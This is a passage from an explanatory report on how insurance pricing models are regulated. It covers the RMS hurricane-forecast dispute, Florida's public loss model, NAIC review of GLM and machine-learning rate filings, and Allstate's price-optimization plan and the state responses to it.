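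Pielke was harsher about the panels. By then RMS was showing the experts a set of statistical models, and he argued that this method largely determined the answer in advance, so a group of monkeys would have reached the same result. RMS replied that it consulted leading climatologists, used a very wide range of forecasting methods, and learned from every season, including quiet ones.

AIR dropped its five-year forecast in 2007 in favor of a version based on warm-ocean years, which raised estimated losses nationwide by 16% rather than 40%. RMS went back to the long-run average for many clients, according to Gray, but kept selling the medium-term version. RMS later defended its method, saying that it combined many models and that references to expert panels were about a decade out of date (InsuranceERM, *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling*).

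### Beyond the commission's reach

RMS could keep promoting the forecast for everything except Florida's residential rate filings. After the withdrawal, it told insurers and reinsurers to manage their risks with the five-year version and to use the historical one for Florida compliance. Credit rating agencies also used the forecast, which implied that insurers were $82 billion short of the capital they needed. That figure does not measure what homeowners paid.

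The forecast still raised homeowners' premiums through reinsurance, whose prices no state approves. A reinsurer that expects more hurricanes can charge an insurer more, and the insurer can pass that cost on to homeowners even if it uses the commission's historical average for its own expected losses. Gray reports that reinsurance can account for more than a third of a coastal homeowner's premium.

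In 2006 the average cost of reinsurance in Florida rose from $9.90 to $20 per $100 of exposure, according to St. John's series, which The Pulitzer Prizes republished. The forecast was only one cause. Reinsurers had just paid heavily for Hurricane Katrina, and several executives told investors that they were holding back coverage to get higher prices. Nobody has determined how much of the increase the forecast caused.

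Consumer groups objected that insurers had broken a promise. When insurers introduced catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew, they had said prices would stay stable after a disaster because the models already accounted for such events. Other states followed Florida's lead. In 2014 South Carolina's insurance department banned "short-term", "near-term", "medium-term" and "warm-phase" versions of the models, and any other version with a similar effect.

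The state's own reinsurer, the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, blends several models to limit the damage from one modeling company's mistake. It gives the most weight to models whose results are closest together and much less to outliers, as its chief operating officer explained in Insurance Journal's *Florida Braces as RMS Model Makes Landfall* (2011). Blending would have helped less in 2006, when all three leading modeling companies raised their loss estimates by 35% to 40%.

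### How far accepted models differ

In the RMS dispute, two versions of the same model differed by 40% for Florida because of one input. Models from different companies differ in many inputs at once. The slide presentation *Comparison of Hurricane Loss Projection Models* (2008) describes a test that combined publicly available parts: nine ways of modelling wind, four of surface friction, nine of damage and three of storm frequency. The researchers ran all 972 possible models for each Florida county and plotted the highest, median and lowest results.

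The accepted models also change over time. Jessica Weinkle, then Pielke's doctoral student, found that the estimated probability of a Category 5 hurricane hitting Florida had apparently doubled in several models since earlier filings (Pielke 2012). Such storms are so rare that new landfalls alone could hardly justify a change of that size.

*The Prediction Racket*, Weinkle's 2013 dissertation, argues that Florida's officials look to the models to reduce uncertainty and end up describing ever more risk. *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (Weinkle and Pielke 2017) responds to calls for insurance prices to reflect the "true" risk by questioning whether science can measure that risk accurately and whether the measurement can and should decide the price. This criticism also applies to the historical average, because choosing it is a policy decision about who should bear the uncertainty,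 even though it looks technical.

In 2007 the commission approved a report for the speaker of the state House that compared the models. The methods for deciding which model is best are limited, however. The checks that the rating agency Moody's described in 1997 do not compare a model's predictions with later events. Pielke, Dowton and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record*, list these checks as examining the historical data, varying the inputs, comparing the models with one another, and reading the modellers' résumés.

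### A public model as a check on private ones

Florida's Legislature commissioned its own model, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, in 2001, during a controversy over private modellers' secrecy. Shahid Hamid, a finance professor at Florida International University, led the work. The state put data from the model online in 2006, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2006). The commission was due to review the model in May 2007 but agreed to postpone the review so that the team could make changes. It accepted the model that August.

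The insurance regulator now uses the model as a benchmark when reviewing insurers' requests. *Loss modeling to drive insurance premiums determination*, from the UN disaster risk office (UNDRR), says this has lowered rates in some cases and raised them in others, where an insurer needed more money to stay solvent. The model also provides a basis for discounts on stronger houses. For a $300,000 masonry home built in Miami in 1990, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a median 2023 premium of $21,000 without storm protection and $10,078 with it.

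The model is only partly open, though more so than its commercial competitors. The team publishes its equations, assumptions and algorithms but withholds the source code "to ensure its integrity". State law also makes insurers' detailed claims data confidential, and the university publishes a yearly summary instead.

The team's 2025 ranking of the six accepted models by statewide losses, which omits the dollar amounts, puts Karen Clark & Company highest, the public model third, and CoreLogic, now Cotality, lowest. A model in the middle can help a regulator spot an unusual filing, but its position doesn't show that it is right, because every modeller relies on much the same record of past storms.

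The team's better evidence is a comparison with actual claims. Across 66 combinations of storm and insurer, the correlation between modelled and actual losses was 0.965. Some of that correlation is automatic, since a large insurer in a severe storm will have high modelled and actual losses. The team also reports a statistical test that found no significant difference between the two, but the test's figures imply 76 pairs, ten more than the stated number. Outsiders can notice this discrepancy only because the team publishes its results.

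Claims are useful for testing how well a model predicts damage once a storm has arrived, and each hurricane produces thousands of them. They provide almost no evidence of how often storms will arrive, which is what RMS and the commission disagreed about. To estimate storm frequency, the public model's team has the same short record of landfalls as everyone else.

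## How regulators review a pricing model in a rate filing

Florida's commission examines a few hurricane models over several months, with a team of outside specialists. State insurance departments review far more pricing models for cars and homes, usually with their own staff and often against a deadline. ZestyAI, a company that sells property risk analytics, counted 20,183 approved home, car and commercial property filings in the year to May 8, 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Regulator Objections Quantified* (2026). Not all of them contained a new model, but the total indicates the workload.

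### From submission to decision

In most states, an insurer submits its filing through the System for Electronic Rate and Form Filing (SERFF), which the NAIC runs. The filing contains the proposed prices, the rules for calculating them and the evidence behind them. Regulators can see only the filings made in their own state.

Some rate filing data is public. The Oklahoma Insurance Department's *2025 PPA SERFF State Rate Change Report* (2026) lists car insurance filings by tracking number, date and average change. In 2025, GM National Insurance cut its rates by 22.3%, while Goodville Mutual raised its rates by 12% and later by another 3%. One GEICO filing shows an average change of 0%. An average of zero can include large increases for some customers offset by cuts for others, so reviewers also need to see how a change varies across policyholders.

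The department assigns the filing to a reviewer, who sends the insurer an objection letter if something is missing or unconvincing. An objection is a question or a demand, not a rejection. Colorado, for example, asked Allstate (2016) which characteristics put a customer in a particular "micro-segment". The insurer revises its documents and replies through SERFF. Some states enter each objection separately, while others attach one file with all their findings, as SERFF's *Responding to an Objection Letter with No Objections* explains. The exchange may go through several rounds before the department approves or disapproves the filing, or the insurer withdraws it. Under file and use, customers may already be paying the new price by then.

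ZestyAI found that 44% of the approved filings it studied drew at least one objection, which added a median of 38 days. The share was 53.2% for homeowners' insurance and 50.7% for personal car insurance. The study did not cover filings that regulators refused. In more than 20 states, objections to car insurance filings were most often about the support for generalized linear models (GLMs) and rating factors, according to Insurance Edge (2026). Regulators often asked insurers how they had chosen their variables, tested the model and built new factors.

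Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI argues that delay hurts customers, because a 9% increase that stalls for a year becomes a 15% increase. His figures imply that costs grow by about 5.5% a year. At that pace, the median delay of 38 days would raise a 9% increase to only about 9.6%. A few long delays could still hurt customers significantly, and Rehor adds that a delay in one state can push back an insurer's changes in three or four others.

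### How two coefficients become a price

Suppose a car insurer files a GLM with a base price of $800, which already includes expenses and profit. The model has a coefficient of 0.18 for drivers who caused an accident in the past three years and −0.11 for cars driven less than 7,500 miles a year. Undoing the logarithm turns each coefficient into a factor:

- e^0.18 ≈ 1.197, or about 20% more
- e^−0.11 ≈ 0.896, or about 10% less

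A driver with a recent accident and a low-mileage car would pay $800 × 1.197 × 0.896, or about $858. If the insurer first rounded the factors to 1.20 and 0.90, the price would be $864. Rounding choices like this are one reason a reviewer needs the exact order of calculation. For complicated plans, the NAIC suggests that the insurer could supply a spreadsheet that computes the price.

The two factors are easy to read, which is a big advantage of a GLM. A reviewer can check separately whether the evidence supports each one.

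### What a reviewer asks about each coefficient

The reviewer first finds out which companies, states and years the data come from, how the insurer handled missing values, and whether it capped very large claims. A few very large injury claims among drivers with recent accidents could account for much of the 0.18. Insurers often build models on countrywide data, so they also have to explain why the data suit the state where they are filing. The NAIC's white paper, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, gives murder or theft data in a model of wind damage as an example of data that would need an explanation.

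Next comes statistical significance. Every fitted coefficient has a standard error, which measures how much it would tend to vary from one sample of data to another. Suppose the standard errors are 0.05 for the accident coefficient and 0.07 for the mileage coefficient. The usual 95% confidence intervals are then:

| | Coefficient | 95% interval | Factor implied by the interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
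| Recent accident | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.28 | 1.09 to 1.32 | about 0.0003 |
| Low mileage | −0.11 | −0.25 to 0.03 | 0.78 to 1.03 | about 0.12 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the characteristic made no difference. The NAIC advises regulators to question p-values above 5%, so the insurer would have to defend its mileage discount. It might defend the discount as sensible business judgment, since it is plausible that people who drive less have fewer accidents.

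A low p-value can mislead when an insurer has tested many variables, a problem the NAIC calls data dredging. If an insurer tests 1,000 useless variables and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.001 or lower is about 63%. If the insurer files only that variable, its evidence looks strong, and a reviewer can't tell otherwise without knowing how many variables it tried.

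The reviewer then checks whether the coefficient is stable across years. If the insurer refits the model to each of three years and the accident coefficient is 0.16, 0.21 and 0.17, the effect is probably real. Mileage coefficients of −0.24, −0.10 and 0.02 would suggest that one unusual year produced most of the discount. Even a stable coefficient can go out of date, for example if safety technology in newer cars reduces the number of claims.

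To test the model's predictions, the insurer builds it on part of its data, the training data, and sets the rest aside. It sorts the policies it set aside by predicted cost, divides them into 20 equal groups, and compares the average predicted and actual costs in each group. If the model predicts $300 for the cheapest group and $900 for the most expensive, actual averages of $310 and $880 suggest that it predicts well. Actual averages of $420 and $640 would mean that the model's factors are too strong and exaggerate the differences between customers.

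This test covers the whole model, so it can miss one bad variable among twenty good ones. Reviewers therefore also check variables individually, and may compare each factor with the raw claims data, which don't account for a customer's other characteristics. The NAIC would accept a factor of 1.25 from the model where the raw data give 1.5, because other variables could explain the gap. If the raw data give 0.7, the model has turned a discount into a surcharge, and the reviewer should ask why.

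The insurer should also give a rational explanation for why each characteristic would raise or lower claims. This is easy for recent accidents, since risky habits tend to persist.

Finally, the reviewer compares the model's factors with the ones the insurer has chosen. Suppose the insurer applies a factor of 1.35 to drivers with a recent accident, instead of the model's 1.197. The driver in the example then pays about $967 instead of $858, and the model doesn't support the extra $109. The NAIC's checklist has insurers highlight any difference of more than 10%. The reviewer also checks whether the insurer is moving its current factor toward the model's. If the current factor is 1.10 and the model indicates 1.20, a move to 1.15 makes sense, but a cut to 1.05 needs an explanation.

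### A practice filing full of mistakes

The NAIC has also produced an invented filing, *Golden Price Model v2.0*, for the fictional "Golden Retriever Insurance Company". Many of the filing's faults look deliberate, and it shows more clearly than most real filings what a careful reader could catch.

The model covers a million car-years, 40,602 claims and about $461 million of losses in five Midwestern states. The company writes that it used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but its own table shows 70% and 30%. It says it chose an identity link to get factors that multiply, but that requires a log link, because an identity link makes effects add. It also says it assumed that losses follow a gamma distribution because this allows for policies with no losses, but a gamma distribution cannot produce a zero, and about 96% of the car-years had no claim.

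The test results, however, look excellent. The Gini coefficient, which measures how sharply a model separates low-cost customers from high-cost ones, is 0.2887 on the training data and 0.2890 on the test data, so the model apparently does just as well on new policies. A reviewer who looked only at the test results would have little reason to object, even though the company has described a model that could not have produced them.

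The variables are worse, because the company tested everything available from a consumer database and kept whatever had a low p-value, without stating how many variables it tried. It kept purchases of Fender guitars, actuarial seminars and "Cold Play" concert tickets. It claims that guitarists have good taste and so avoid "distasteful activities such as car accidents". For its credit-style insurance score, it offers only the low p-value, which is not an explanation.

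The database covers about 70% of Americans. The company describes concert ticket buyers as poor decision makers, and it applies the same factor to people it can't find in the database. It also set some factors according to "market considerations" and "current underwriting appetite". Neither phrase refers to the cost of insuring anyone, so a reviewer would have to ask whether those factors are unfairly discriminatory.

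### Seventy-nine items in four levels

The white paper sets out what reviewers should try to achieve and then lists what they may need from the insurer. The NAIC groups its best practices under four aims:

1. Make sure that the rates meet the three legal tests.
2. Understand the data and every part of the model.
3. Evaluate how the model works with the rest of the pricing plan and improves it.
4. Enable competition and innovation, including by protecting confidential models and reviewing them promptly.

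The fourth aim can conflict with the other three, since every extra question takes time. The NAIC tells regulators not to request information that doesn't help them understand the filing.

An appendix lists 79 information elements for GLMs in car and home insurance, and the NAIC ranks each by importance.

| Level | When a reviewer needs it | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review | 33 | How the insurer divided data between training and testing |
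| 2 | To continue with all but the most basic models | 23 | How the insurer tested the model's stability over time |
| 3 | When earlier answers leave concerns | 15 | A rational explanation for each variable's effect |
| 4 | When serious concerns remain | 8 | Variables the insurer considered but did not use |

The NAIC expects insurers to already have documents for more than half of the items. About a quarter would take a little analysis, and another quarter would take more. The items are compulsory only if a state requires them, because the white paper is guidance and does not change state law.

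Most of the ranking is sensible, but the list of unused variables seems badly placed at level 4. It is the best evidence of data dredging, yet reviewers typically request it only when they already have serious doubts. The variables in the practice filing are silly enough to make a reviewer suspicious. If data dredging had turned up a more ordinary variable, such as the age of a customer's bank account, the reviewer would have no reason to ask for the list.

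### Does every variable need an explanation?

In 2025, the NAIC drafted a manual for its own model reviewers that put the rational explanation on a checklist of "essential information", which staff request before writing a full assessment. The white paper had ranked this item at level 3. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group with nearly 1,500 member insurers, asked the NAIC to remove the item.

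In a letter published in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2025), NAMIC argued that insurers choose variables because they correlate with losses. It said that requiring an explanation could introduce "subjectivity biases" that ratemaking practice does not support, because people can interpret the same explanation differently.

NAIC staff kept the requirement. In a margin note on the draft, one reviewer disagreed with NAMIC, writing that regulators wanted the explanations because of the white paper, and four colleagues agreed with the reviewer.

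NAMIC is right that these explanations are subjective, and people can invent one for almost anything, including the concert tickets in the practice filing. If the mileage coefficient in the example were positive instead of negative, the insurer could argue that people who seldom drive are out of practice.

But NAMIC's alternative relies entirely on correlation, which is weakest as evidence when an insurer has tested thousands of variables. An explanation gives the reviewer a claim to examine. If an insurer says that households with more cars drive each car less, the reviewer can ask for mileage data. The white paper doesn't require insurers to prove causation, and where no rational explanation exists it suggests only that "greater scrutiny may be appropriate". The requirement seems worth the modest burden it adds when it is used to prompt more questions, but it would be much harder to defend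 as a reason to reject a variable that had passed every other test.

### Customers whose data are missing

Even a well-supported variable causes trouble when the insurer doesn't know its value for a particular customer. Many insurers create an "unknown" category with its own factor for these cases. At a meeting in November 2025, Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania's insurance department said that such categories appeared in countless filings. Some insurers had assigned customers to them because a vendor's computer was down or someone had mistyped a name.

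In one filing, the vendor could not supply a score for 45% of policies. In another, the rate for an "unknown" territory was more than 1,000% higher than the rate for a known one, so a policy priced at $800 in the known territory would cost more than $8,800 in the unknown one. Pennsylvania's insurance department raised the problem three times before the insurer removed the rate, and could approve the filing only after that. McKenney's account doesn't identify the insurer.

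Roosevelt Mosley, an actuary whom an insurers' trade group had invited to speak, told the same task force that missing data can be informative. He also defended variables with many missing values, arguing that if an insurer has data on three customers in four, using the variable gives those three a more accurate price. McKenney answered that the fourth customer's price was still inaccurate.

They also discussed which factor would be neutral for a customer with missing data. Suppose half the customers get a discount factor of 0.97 and the other half get 1.00, for an average of 0.985. To collect the same total, the insurer has to raise its base price from $800 to about $812. A customer with missing data then pays $812 with a factor of 1.00, the same as someone who failed to qualify for the discount, or $800 with a factor of 0.985. Mosley said he preferred the average in this example, and Pennsylvania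 recommends it wherever an "unknown" category is valid.

Pennsylvania has also drafted a regulation that would require insurers to ask customers for the missing information, except for variables where no more than 2.5% of the data are missing. A Florida official called it unworkable to ask every consumer about every item, according to the August minutes from NAIC. Missouri's representative saw no need for the task force to do anything further. Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America objected that people can get copies of their credit reports and correct mistakes, but have no comparable way to check the other data that insurers use.

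### Models without coefficients

Much of this review depends on having one number for each characteristic. Some newer models, such as regularized GLMs, still provide one. A regularized GLM adds a penalty that pulls its coefficients toward zero, so factors based on thin data become weaker. The NAIC explains in an appendix to the white paper that a penalty of zero usually gives the same result as an ordinary GLM. The task force was considering that appendix for adoption in NAIC (2024).

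P-values are less useful for a penalized model, so reviewers accept other evidence that its coefficients are stable. For example, the insurer can fit the model to at least 100 random resamples of its data and report how much each coefficient varies.

Tree-based models are a bigger change because they have no single factor for a recent accident, such as 1.20, that a reviewer could challenge. A decision tree splits customers by a series of yes-or-no questions, and methods such as random forests and gradient boosting combine hundreds or thousands of trees. In such a model, a recent accident might add 35% to the price for a young driver but 5% for an older one who drives little.

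The NAIC's checklist for tree-based models replaces the table of coefficients with several kinds of evidence. The insurer reports settings such as the number and depth of the trees, ranks the variables by their contribution, and shows how the error falls as more trees are added. It also provides at least one plot for every variable, such as a partial dependence plot. To make one for age, the insurer sets every customer's age to 25 and averages the model's predictions, then does the same for 26, 27 and so on. The insurer must explain the resulting curve.

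Because such a curve is an average, it can hide the effects that led the insurer to choose a tree model. If a characteristic raises the price by 20% for half of customers and lowers it by 20% for the other half, the curve may be flat. Reviewers can see more of this variation in Shapley plots, which divide individual predictions among the variables, but neither kind of plot fully describes the model.

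The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) objected to part of the checklist, arguing that a new tree model has no "current factor" to compare with a proposed one and that a table of every possible combination of characteristics would not be feasible. Both points are fair, though the NAIC lists such a table as only one of three ways to document a model completely, along with diagrams of every tree and a full set of splitting rules. It classes this documentation as "sometimes needed". A regulator with the full rules could recompute any customer's price, but that would not show whether the price was justified.

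For neural networks, the checklist focuses on models that classify images, such as aerial photographs of roofs. Insurers explain who labelled the training images, how often the labellers agreed, and in which seasons the pictures were taken. They also report the model's errors. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 roofs as bad, 80 of those are bad, and it misses another 40 bad roofs. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 67%, and 20 owners of sound roofs could face higher prices. The insurer supplies heat maps for ten images in each category of error, showing the areas that most influenced the result. The NAIC also asks whether anyone has compared the model's output with actual roof inspections, probably the most useful question on the list.

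The data section of this checklist has no item for a rational explanation of each variable. That makes sense for images, since nobody can explain why one pixel should predict a claim. But as a result, the requirement NAMIC disputed applies most fully to the models that were easiest to understand.

### The NAIC's technical reviewers

Many insurance departments have no actuary on staff or little money to hire one. The NAIC started planning its model review service in 2018, and by 2019 it had built its process and a confidential database of reviews. The service is free to states that sign an agreement. Some states sign only as a precaution, for example in case their one modeling expert resigns.

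A regulator first checks the database to see whether the service has already reviewed the model. If not, the regulator collects the documents and sends the service a request, and its staff reply within two business days with a completion date. The staff write a technical report and later help assess the insurer's answers to the state's objections. They also mark unresolved questions by priority, and the state may call the insurer to settle the important ones.

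According to the June 2025 draft of the manual, the NAIC's staff do not write the objections or analyze whether a model's results correlate with characteristics that are illegal to use, such as race. They also do not analyze disparate impact, which occurs when a model disadvantages a protected group even without using the characteristic directly. The white paper left guidance on proxies and disparate impact for possible future work. A model could therefore get a thorough technical review but no test for this kind of bias, unless the state ran one itself.

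The NAIC can review only a limited number of models. The draft allowed each state two initial reviews a month and reserved at least four places a month for states with short legal deadlines. NAMIC said that members generally found the NAIC's reviews slower than the states' own, and it urged departments to rebuild their staffs. It also objected to giving priority to the largest insurers. APCIA argued that size is a poor guide to risk because large companies often have better modellers, and suggested using complaint rates or the quality of a company's model governance instead. The NAIC can reasonably reply that an error at a large insurer affects more customers and that one report can serve many states. However, giving large insurers priority leaves smaller companies' models to the departments that may have the least expertise.

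The task force revised the manual and adopted it on November 4, 2025, with one abstention. The revised checklists addressed some of the industry's smaller complaints. For example, APCIA had objected to listing the credentials of everyone on a modelling team, and the new version covers only the lead modeller and the actuary who reviews the model.

### Who can read the review

State law determines which parts of a filing are confidential. The NAIC's standard agreement with a state requires the NAIC to resist outside requests for confidential material and to notify the state. NAMIC wanted more protection. It praised Maine's agreement but warned that other states' laws may be weaker. It also asked for a list of participating states and each one's legal authority to share filings. The NAIC doesn't publish which states have signed.

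Allstate asked the NAIC to notify a company when NAIC staff are reviewing its filing and to eventually share their report with the company. This could help the company correct a reviewer's mistake or improve its next filing, but it could also teach companies what reviewers tend to miss. Under the draft, a company learns about the NAIC's concerns only through the state's questions, and customers may learn nothing.

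Confidentiality is hardest to manage when an insurer uses a vendor's model. For example, a GLM may use a credit-based score or a driving score that a vendor calculates with its own model. The NAIC advises regulators to review the vendor's model as they would the insurer's own, starting with its name, version, variables and data sources. Regulators can also speak directly to the vendor. But the insurer's contract may forbid public disclosure, and regulators often can't get the customer data they would need to reproduce a score. With catastrophe models, regulators should also check the settings, including whether the insurer used a long-term or short-term view of hurricane risk, which was the central issue in the RMS dispute.

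If another state has already approved a vendor's model, or the same state approved it in an earlier filing, the reviewer may review it less thoroughly. This saves time, but a mistake in the first review can affect every insurer that uses the model. The NAIC advises reviewers to confirm that the model is the same version and notes that later claims data may undermine an earlier approval.

An NAIC working group has proposed that certain vendors register with regulators if their products directly affect consumers. In March 2026 the group was considering industry comments that could narrow the requirement, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). Registration could let regulators question the company that built a model instead of each insurer that uses it.

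## Allstate's pricing plan in Maryland and other states

In 2014, Maryland's insurance regulator rejected an Allstate car insurance plan that set prices partly by how likely each customer was to leave, a practice known as price optimization. A review that checks only a model's statistics could easily miss this, because the model can predict accurately who will leave even if the insurer's use of those predictions is illegal.

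Suppose an insurer expects two drivers, Ann and Ben, to cost the same to insure, so its normal price for both is $600. A second model predicts that Ann will renew even if her price rises and that Ben will not, so the insurer raises Ann's price to $648 and keeps Ben's at $600. The extra $48 does not reflect a higher cost of insuring Ann, so the difference would ordinarily be unfair discrimination. If anything, Ann should pay less, since insurers usually spend more to win a customer than to keep one.

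Price optimization was already common. In a 2013 survey from Earnix, which sells price optimization software, 45% of 73 insurance executives and pricing staff in the US and Canada said their companies used the practice, and another 29% said theirs planned to. In Insurance Journal's *Minnesota Bars Use of Price Optimization in Insurance Rates* (2015), Minnesota's commissioner noted that older and poorer customers are more likely to stay with their insurer, so they are the most likely to pay extra.

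### Three premiums for every customer

Allstate had built a new model of expected losses and wanted to move its Maryland customers toward the prices the model implied. For some customers, the old and new prices differed by thousands of dollars. Allstate's filing listed three six-month premiums for each customer: the current one, the "indicated" one from the new model, and the "selected" one that Allstate would charge.

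Allstate calculated the selected premium in an extra step called Complementary Group Rating (CGR), which multiplied the customer's price by a factor. It looked up the factor in a 1,101-page table by territory, years with the previous insurer, and the birthdate and gender of the oldest driver. In its 2016 letter to Colorado, Allstate called the choice of these four characteristics "somewhat arbitrary", because they only had to identify each policy closely enough to give it its own factor.

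The Colorado letter also explains how Allstate chose the factors. The selected premium had to fall between the current and indicated premiums, the percentage change had to stay within set limits, and total premium had to stay the same. Among the combinations of factors that met these requirements, Allstate picked the one it expected to keep the most vehicles insured, using two "retention models" that predicted which customers would leave. In Maryland, the inputs to one of these models included the customer's current premium and last three premium changes.

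### What Maryland asked for

On a conference call in December 2013, Maryland's regulator raised concerns about the details of the models and how Allstate assigned each policy its factor. Allstate replied in January 2014 with lists of the variables and an explanation of a table that set out all three premiums row by row.

In May 2014 Geoffrey Cabin of the Maryland Insurance Administration disapproved the filing. Insurers often limit rate increases while they phase in a new model, to avoid shocking customers, but Cabin wrote that Allstate's limits did not treat customers with similar risks equally.

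Maryland's questions also produced a public record that outsiders could analyze. Reporters at The Markup (2020), a nonprofit news organization, found the customer table in the state's online filing database several years later. They had looked through hundreds of Allstate filings, and no other had enough detail for the analysis. In Louisiana and Georgia, Allstate marked even the list of variables in its retention models confidential.

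### What the reporters found

The Markup carried out the investigation with Consumer Reports (2020), a consumer organization. The filing covered 92,792 policies, and the reporters dropped 70 whose ZIP codes had no matching census data. They first ran a regression that predicted the selected premium from the current and indicated premiums. It fitted most customers well but not a small cluster, all with increases above 9.5%. In its account of the method, The Markup (2020) divides the customers into three groups:

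| Selected change | Policies | Share | What the new loss model indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, or a cut of up to 0.5% | 48,700 | 52.5% | A median cut of $150 |
| An increase of up to about 5% | 42,191 | 45.5% | A median increase of 21.8% |
| An increase of 9.5% to 20% | 1,831 | 2.0% | Generally an increase of $381 or more |

Everyone in the third group was already paying at least $1,883.97 for six months, more than twice the median. Customers above that threshold who were due an increase of at least $381 could have their premiums raised by up to 20%. For customers below it, the limit was about 5%. The rule had 200 exceptions, mostly customers just above the threshold who got the lower limit.

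The reporters then fitted a decision tree to 80% of the policies and tested it on the rest. The tree found 356 of the 366 large increases in the test data, with only seven false alarms, so a few simple rules could reproduce the main pattern of a very complicated process. It also put 99.69% of the test policies in the right group, but that is weaker evidence because a tree that got every large increase wrong could still have scored about 98%.

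Two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County illustrate the pattern. One was paying $2,617.42 and the other $814.48, and the indicated increase for both was almost 22%. The first man's premium would have risen by 20.0%, to about 99% of his indicated premium, and the second's by 4.8%, to about 86% of his.

Customers whom Allstate was already overcharging, by its own estimate, fared worst. One was paying $6,149.75 when his indicated premium was $1,795.52, and Allstate planned to lower his premium by $5.83. In total, these customers would have lost more than $10.5 million in discounts in the first six months. Customers aged 63 or older who were owed a discount were due a median of $163.79 but would have received $1.64. The large increases also fell disproportionately on people in ZIP codes where more than 75% of residents were not white.

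The Markup called the result a "suckers list" and inferred that Allstate was judging customers' willingness to overpay by how much they already paid. That inference goes a little beyond the data, because the reporters could see the prices but could not run the retention models. Allstate's stated goal could produce the same pattern even if big spenders were no more loyal than anyone else. A 20% increase raises $523 from a $2,617 policy but only $163 from an $814 policy. If each policy covers one car and both customers are equally likely to leave, the first increase brings in three times as much money for the same expected loss of vehicles. A process that must hold total premium constant while keeping the most vehicles would therefore favor large increases on expensive policies. The plan would still be objectionable, because the size of a customer's increase would depend on something other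 than risk.

A similar split appears in Louisiana, where Allstate (2015) gave the regulator a summary of expected changes. Of 10,930 customers due an increase of 20% to 25%, 8,383 would have received 5% or less, and 1,879 would have received 15% to 20%. The summary omits current premiums, so it doesn't show what separated the two groups.

### Allstate's defense

Allstate did not dispute any specific part of the reporters' analysis. It said that its plans complied with state law and that the reporting was misleading because the Maryland plan never took effect. It defended itself more fully in its letters to regulators.

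The main argument for the plan is that every price fell within an "actuarially sound range". The state had approved the rates behind the current premium, and the new model supported the indicated premium, so Allstate considered any price between the two sound. But for the man paying $6,149.75, that range extended down to $1,795.52. Allstate also believed its new model was more accurate, which makes it hard to defend staying so close to the old price.

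Allstate also argued that identical risks would pay the same. Allstate (2014) told Michigan that no part of the plan allowed it to rate them differently. Five months later it told Louisiana that two identical risks could receive different factors, but that its checks had never found two identical risks because the plan used so many characteristics. The legal test, which requires treating like customers alike, has almost no force if no two customers are ever alike. When Louisiana asked about customers who differed only in their shopping habits, Allstate conceded that the one less likely to leave might get the larger increase.

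A better argument is that insurers have always considered competition when choosing rating factors, and that CGR replaced guesswork with data. Allstate (2019) told Georgia that it maximized retention across all its customers and did not look for the largest increase each person would tolerate. But insurers' judgment about competition usually adjusts a factor for a whole class of customers, whereas CGR effectively adjusted the price of each policy.

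### The same plan in other states

Allstate said that by February 2015 it was using the new loss model and CGR in 26 states, but that regulators had approved them in only five. In six of the 26, regulators were still reviewing the plan while customers were already paying rates based on it. The states that have explained their decisions gave very different reasons.

| State | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
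| Maryland | Disapproved, 2014 | Unequal limits on increases for similar risks |
| Florida | Notice of intent to disapprove, 2014; Allstate withdrew | Premiums depended on customers' predicted reactions |
| Louisiana | Allstate withdrew | Price based on the chance of leaving, not on cost |
| Georgia | Disapproved, 2019 | The state does not allow price optimization |
| Arkansas | Allowed | State law bans only discrimination based partly on race, color, creed or national origin |
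| New Mexico | Approved without review | The state's normal practice |

In its *Notice of Intent to Disapprove* (2014), the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation also found Allstate's proposed rates inadequate, because Allstate proposed no overall change when its own figures indicated an increase of 18.2%. The Office found too little support for either the loss model or the retention model.

Arkansas applied a narrower law, but states with similar laws also had different results. The test for unfair discrimination in the Arizona Legislature's *20-383. Rate standards* is much like Colorado's. Colorado had made Allstate remove its retention model, yet the company's Arizona plans still used one in 2020. Michigan asked Allstate directly whether it used price optimization, and Allstate declined to define the term. In 2020, Michigan was also among the ten states where the reporters found a retention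 model in use.

Because many states reviewed the plan, regulators had more chances to catch the fault, and several did. But each refusal protected only that state's customers, and other states could easily miss it. Maryland's public database lists the filing as "withdrawn" and omitted the denial letter. When Louisiana asked in 2015 whether any state had disapproved the plan, Allstate answered that none had. Maryland's regulator told reporter Aaron Sankin that it did not have the letter, so he sent the agency the letter's date and the names of the officials who had received it. The Markup eventually got a copy.

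Allstate's list of approvals was also doubtful. It named five states, including Nevada and West Virginia, but officials in those two later told The Markup that they knew of no Allstate retention model there. Allstate insisted that its plans in both states did contain one. Louisiana's chief actuary, Rich Piazza, said insurers don't disclose such things "unless you ask the right set of questions".

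### The bulletins

In October 2014, Maryland told insurers that price optimization was unfair discrimination and gave those using it until January 1, 2015 to file plans to correct it (Insurance Journal, *Maryland Says Insurers Can't Use 'Price Optimization'*, 2014). By late November 2015, 14 other jurisdictions had issued notices, including California, Ohio, Florida and Pennsylvania (Insurance Journal, 2015). Maine required insurers to disclose in each filing whether they used factors unrelated to risk, so reviewers no longer had to guess what to ask.

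In the same month, the NAIC published a white paper on price optimization. It found no agreed definition but suggested that states list "retention adjustment at an individual level" as a form of unfair discrimination. States defined the term differently. California's notice covered any method of considering a customer's willingness to pay more than other customers, while Missouri's bulletin focused on factors unrelated to risk, such as a person's response to past increases. Allstate quoted Missouri's definition to Georgia as evidence that its plan was not price optimization, although it had used the term to describe its pricing to investors in 2011. Georgia rejected the plan.

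Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026) reports that at least 18 states and the District of Columbia expressly ban price optimization, the same number The Markup gave in 2020.

### Lawsuits and a new bill

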